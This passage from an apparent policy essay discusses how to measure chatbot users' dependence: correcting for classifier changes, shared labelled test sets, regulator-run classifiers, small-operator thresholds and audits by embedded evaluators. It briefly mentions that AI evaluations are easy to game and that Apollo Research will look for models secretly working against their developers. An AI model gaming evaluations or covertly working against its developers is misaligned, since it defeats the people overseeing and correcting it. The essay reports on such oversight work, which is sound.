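| Half-year | Old method | New method | Estimate by the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15% | | 0.15% |
| Second | 0.18% | 0.27% | 0.18% |
| Third | | 0.30% | 0.20% |

In the second half-year, the old method found two-thirds as many cases as the new one. Applying that ratio to the third half-year gives an old-method rate of 0.30% × 0.18 ÷ 0.27 = 0.20%, so the rate has risen by a third since the start. Someone who had only the first old figure and the last new one would think it had doubled.

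The calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same, which it may not. If the extra 0.09 points were all false alarms and their number stayed constant, subtracting them would be better and would give 0.21%. Errors also build up, so if each change of method adds an independent error of about 5%, four changes add about 10%. Companies should therefore save up their improvements and change methods every few years rather than every few months.

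Survey answers are easier to compare across years than classifier results. The question "Have you tried to use it less and failed?" will mean much the same in 2030 as it does now, so the answers could serve as a check on every other published series.

### The same test for every company

Keeping one company's figures consistent doesn't make them comparable with another's. To make them comparable, the companies could run their classifiers on the same set of conversations, already labelled by clinicians. Readers could then use each classifier's recall and specificity to correct its published rate.

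With 1,000 conversations from people in crisis, the test would measure a recall of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Measuring specificity takes far more conversations. If a classifier flags none of n ordinary conversations, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is under 0.01% takes about 30,000 ordinary conversations. At two minutes each, clinicians would need 1,000 hours to check them all. That is expensive for one start-up, but the whole industry could easily afford it and would have to pay only once every few years.

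The closest thing to such a set is probably the more than 50,000 transcripts that Transluce released with its evaluation. A script specifies each simulated user's problem, so the transcripts could help measure recall. They are less suitable for measuring specificity because they contain users in crisis rather than people making ordinary requests, such as for recipes. A regulator would also need its own secret set, because these transcripts are public and researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges.

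An automated judge that works well in one study may still be unable to count rare cases accurately. In ImpactBench, the majority of expert reviewers agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they examined. That is decent agreement for comparing how models behave, but if a classifier were wrong as often about ordinary users and the true rate were 0.15%, false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

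A regulator could supply the classifier used to measure dependence. Each company would run the same program on a random sample of its conversations and report only the totals. This would remove differences in definition and threshold between companies, and no text would leave the company. In the United States it might also weaken the free speech objection, because the government would make the disputed judgment about what counts as dependence.

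A shared classifier wouldn't remove every difference. One built on typed English may do badly on voice conversations, or on a companion app where half the users are playing a character, so the regulator would have to test it on each product. Companies should also keep their own classifiers for finding people who need help. That job requires high recall and constant adjustments, which would stop published figures from being comparable over time.

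### Small operators

Large companies could meet these requirements easily, but a firm with ten employees might not. Ambrose adds that legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states, and warns that different rules in each state would complicate compliance. This is a good argument for one national definition of a session, since definitions that varied by state would also make the companies' figures useless for comparison.

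Exempting small operators altogether would be a mistake, because some of them may have the most dependent users. For example, an assistant with 1.5 million users, 0.1% of them dependent, would have 1,500 dependent users, while a companion app with 200,000 users, 5% of them dependent, would have 10,000. A law that applied only to operators with more than a million users would miss the companion app.

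A threshold based on total time would work better. If the assistant's users average 10 minutes a day and the app's average 90, people spend 15 million minutes a day on the assistant and 18 million on the app, so both firms would have to report. The smaller firm could use the regulator's classifier and a standard questionnaire once a year instead of paying to design its own.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

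Both companies let outside evaluators in during late 2026, but the announced assignments concern the models, not how many users the models harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The consulting firm Accenture will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The safeguard tests could in principle include the classifier for suicide and self-harm, though Anthropic doesn't mention it.

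Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes an internal team that studies how Claude affects people's well-being and relationships. The page also links to a dataset for outside researchers. This work is valuable, but Anthropic still chooses which questions to ask about itself.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors will focus on models "during training and internal use", which excludes use by the public. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, METR will examine one large training run, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

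Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to users, because it will review OpenAI's tests for manipulation as well as deception. Those tests might show that a model tends to keep people talking, but not how many people can't stop. The pilot is also limited. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it lasts six weeks, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and the access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

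Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to say so, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster. An auditor of usage figures should also have the right to say when important evidence has been redacted. Its report would need fewer redactions, because figures such as the share of users who have failed to cut down their use would give other developers little help.

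The audit's funding and the choice of auditor would also need to change. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on all large operators would pool the funding. The regulator should choose the auditor, because a company that approves the staff and controls their access can make an audit lenient without changing the report.

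The audit can be simple. If a company says that 80% of its flagged conversations are real cases, clinicians could check that figure to within about four percentage points by rereading 400 of them. To check the figures for time spent, the auditor could open 50 accounts without telling the company, use each for a known number of minutes a day, and see whether the company's records put them in the right time bands.
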